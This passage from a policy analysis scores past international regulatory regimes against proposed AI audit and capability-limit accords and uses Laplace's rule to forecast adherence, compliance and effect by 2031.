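| Governments do not want the output | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 to 1.25 |
| Detection | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Few firms | 1.25 | 1.33 | −0.08 | −0.75 to 0.33 |

The backstop tracked compliance best, followed by profit, and neither result depends on any single case. The gap for governments' own interests is much less stable, falling to 0.25 when tobacco is excluded and rising to 1.25 when Responsible Care is excluded.

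Industry concentration is the only criterion on which AI scores 2, but it did not predict compliance in the earlier cases. There were few cigarette makers and reactor vendors, and they complied only in part. The chemical weapons treaty covers thousands of plants, and their owners have mostly complied.

With only seven cases, some of these matches could be due to chance. There are 35 ways to choose four cases out of seven, so a criterion with four top scores has a 1 in 35 chance of matching the four compliant cases by luck. Across six criteria, the chance of at least one such match is as much as 17 per cent.

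The scoring scheme is least useful for predicting how much effect an agreement will have. Only the ozone treaty has good evidence of a large effect, even though the nuclear operators scored higher than the CFC producers. The evidence differs mostly because researchers can track CFCs in the air but can't observe the accidents that inspections prevented.

### Changing the weights

Equal weights are arbitrary, so the next table tries three alternatives. The figure in brackets is the highest possible total.

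| Case | Equal (12) | Profit and backstop doubled (16) | Concentration dropped (10) | Concentration tripled (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators' institute | 12 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| CFCs | 11 | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| Chemical weapons | 9 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Bank capital | 8 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| Nuclear exports | 7 | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| AI: audits and disclosure | 7 | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| Tobacco | 6 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
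| Responsible Care | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| AI: limit on capability or pace | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The audit accord ties with nuclear exports in every column, and the limit comes last in three of the four. AI moves up the ranking only when concentration has triple weight. The audit accord then ranks above bank capital and chemical weapons, and the limit ranks above Responsible Care, but concentration is the criterion with the worst record.

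The abandoned protocol on biological weapons is an eighth case. It scores about 3, with one point each for profit, outside supply and governments' interests, and none for the rest. It never took effect, so nobody can judge compliance, but it counts as a failure of adherence. The other seven all took effect, so the record looks better than it would if it included every agreement that negotiators attempted.

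### Forecasts for 2031

A short record can give misleadingly certain answers. If two attempts out of two failed, the plain success rate is zero, which is too pessimistic for a third. Laplace's rule, an old correction for this, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimate = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

An outcome counts as a success here if it scores 2. For AI, adherence means that by December 2031 a law or accord containing the main rules covers the developers of most frontier models. Compliance and effect are defined as they were for the earlier cases. Each step counts only if the one before it succeeded.

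The chemical weapons, bank capital, nuclear exports and tobacco cases all scored within two points of the audit accord. Three of the four achieved adherence, which gives a chance of (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 67 per cent. Firms mostly complied in two of those three, so the same formula gives 60 per cent for compliance, and the chance of both is 40 per cent. Across the full set of cases, four had good compliance and one of those had a large proven effect, which gives 33 per cent for that step. The chance of adherence, compliance and a large proven effect together is therefore about 13 per cent.

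The cases closest to a limit on capability or pace are tobacco, Responsible Care and the biological protocol. None achieved full adherence, so the estimated chance of it is (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 20 per cent. Firms complied only partly in the two that operated, so the estimated chance of full compliance is (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 25 per cent. The chance of both is 5 per cent. Multiplying by the same 33 per cent puts the chance of a large proven effect at about 2 per cent.

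The next two columns add one imaginary case, which either succeeds at all three steps or fails at the first. The forecast range then allows for what has already happened in AI.

| Accord and outcome | From the record | One more success | One more failure | Forecast range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits: formal adherence | 67% | 71% | 57% | 65–85% |
| Audits: firm compliance | 40% | 48% | 34% | 30–55% |
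| Audits: effect | 13% | 20% | 11% | 5–20% |
| Limit: formal adherence | 20% | 33% | 17% | 10–35% |
| Limit: firm compliance | 5% | 13% | 4% | 3–20% |
| Limit: effect | 2% | 6% | 1% | 1–8% |

A single success would raise the estimated chance that firms comply with a limit from 5 to 13 per cent, so these figures are imprecise. They are more reliable evidence that an audit accord has much better prospects than a limit.

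The forecast for adherence to an audit accord is higher than the record because the European Union and three American states have already passed laws with many of the same duties. The range for a limit is wide because a single American law could be enough, since Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. The heads of the leading companies have asked for such a law, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. If Congress passed a limit, it would probably attach serious penalties. Firms mostly complied in all four earlier cases with a strong backstop, so Laplace's rule gives an 83 per cent chance that they would do so again. Multiplying that by the 20 per cent chance of adherence gives about 17 per cent, close to the top of the range for compliance.

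An accident could quickly change the odds of adherence. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on AI may become possible only after a crisis. Five of the seven earlier regimes grew out of a shock or gained strength from one: the ozone hole, India's nuclear test, the bank failures, Bhopal and Three Mile Island. However, Bhopal led to Responsible Care, the weakest of the seven, so an agreement prompted by a crisis may still be weak.

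### A check against 224 treaty studies

In 2022, Hoffman and several colleagues, some of whom also worked on the tobacco study, published the first systematic review of whether treaties work. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises it for policymakers. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Poirier told Nautilus that only about 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine statistically. About 250,000 treaties exist, and *Lessons for COP30*, an article on Earth.Org, mistakenly gives that figure as the number the review analysed.

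Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security showed no significant effect on average. Among these weaker groups, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

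These results agree with the seven cases on backstops, which is reassuring because the review used different evidence. They are also consistent with ranking profit second, if trade and finance treaties work because the countries and firms that comply expect to gain. Poirier said those treaties worked with or without enforcement, which would make sense if members want to comply anyway. The review did not test that explanation.

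Its finding on transparency counts against the audit accord, which relies mainly on disclosure. The finding may not transfer fully, because a treaty under which governments report on themselves is different from a law that sends auditors into a company. It is still a good reason to expect compliance and effect in the lower half of their ranges unless the penalties are serious.

Treaties negotiated among fewer than about five countries also seemed to do better than those with hundreds. That favours a deal between the United States, China and one or two others over a global convention. Measured effects were also larger soon after signing than in later years, so an accord that looks successful in its first year may look worse by its fifth. Some treaties seemed to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments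 signed it for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for breaking it. Polluting chemical companies had a similar reason to join Responsible Care.

The review is weak evidence about any single treaty. The ozone treaty, for example, succeeded even though environmental treaties as a group showed no significant effect. The 53 treaties are a tiny share of all treaties, and researchers chose them partly because data existed. Most of the studies also measured outcomes in countries and did not examine firms separately.

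### Hindsight and disagreement over scores

The strong match between the criteria and the outcomes is partly a reason for suspicion. Anyone who scores these cases already knows how they ended, and may unconsciously score a successful treaty too generously. The six criteria also came from these cases, so the cases cannot test them independently. In a better test, one group would score agreements using only their texts and markets, and another would judge the outcomes.

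Scorers would also disagree about individual cells. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments agreed on 76 per cent of their yes-or-no answers. At the same rate, two scorers would disagree on about 13 of the 54 cells here.

The comparison between the two AI accords would hold despite considerable disagreement about the scores. The limit already has the maximum score for concentration, and raising each of its other five scores by one point would bring its total to 8, level with bank capital. A critic would therefore have to think all five were too low to put a limit among the cases where firms mostly complied. The audit accord's total is more sensitive, since changing two scores by one point each could raise it to 9, level with chemical weapons, or lower it to 5, below tobacco.

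### Speed and military value

AI changes much faster than any of the earlier controlled products. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the longest lead since then lasted a little over three months. Treaties take far longer to write. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) note in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that 19 countries negotiated a 26 per cent tariff cut in eight months in 1947, but 125 countries took 91 months to agree on 38 per cent in the round that began in 1986. At the recent pace, the lead in AI could change about 30 times in 91 months.

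Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central institution may be too rigid to adapt, and that lobbyists would need to capture only one body. They suggest regular renegotiation, expiry dates and agreements that members can extend in parts. The ozone treaty worked somewhat like this, starting with a modest cut that its members tightened every few years. But chemical companies needed years to build a plant, so a review every two or three years could keep up with the industry. An AI accord would have to let a technical body change thresholds within months, and governments rarely give up that much control.

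Military value is harder to compare. Governments have limited weapons they very much wanted, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the START treaties on nuclear arms. Under the first treaty, according to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors stayed at certain sites around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a controlled item. Russia stopped inspections under a later treaty in August 2022, though both countries said they would keep to its numerical limits. START therefore suggests that a 0 for governments' interests does not rule out an agreement. However, missile makers sold only to governments, whereas a limit on AI would also deprive companies of most of their growth from private customers.

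A limit on AI scores 0 for both profit and governments' interests, and tobacco is the only earlier case that does the same. Even that comparison may be too optimistic about AI, because selling fewer cigarettes does not put a country behind a military rival, as limiting AI could.

Hatz argues that even cases very different from AI can be useful, because they can show which methods will not transfer. One example in her review bears on the hardest score to change. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology because it saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead. On this account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later because both superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the weapons spreading. The American and Chinese governments might come to want a limit on AI for similar reasons,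 but only if each feared the technology at least as much as it feared the other's lead.
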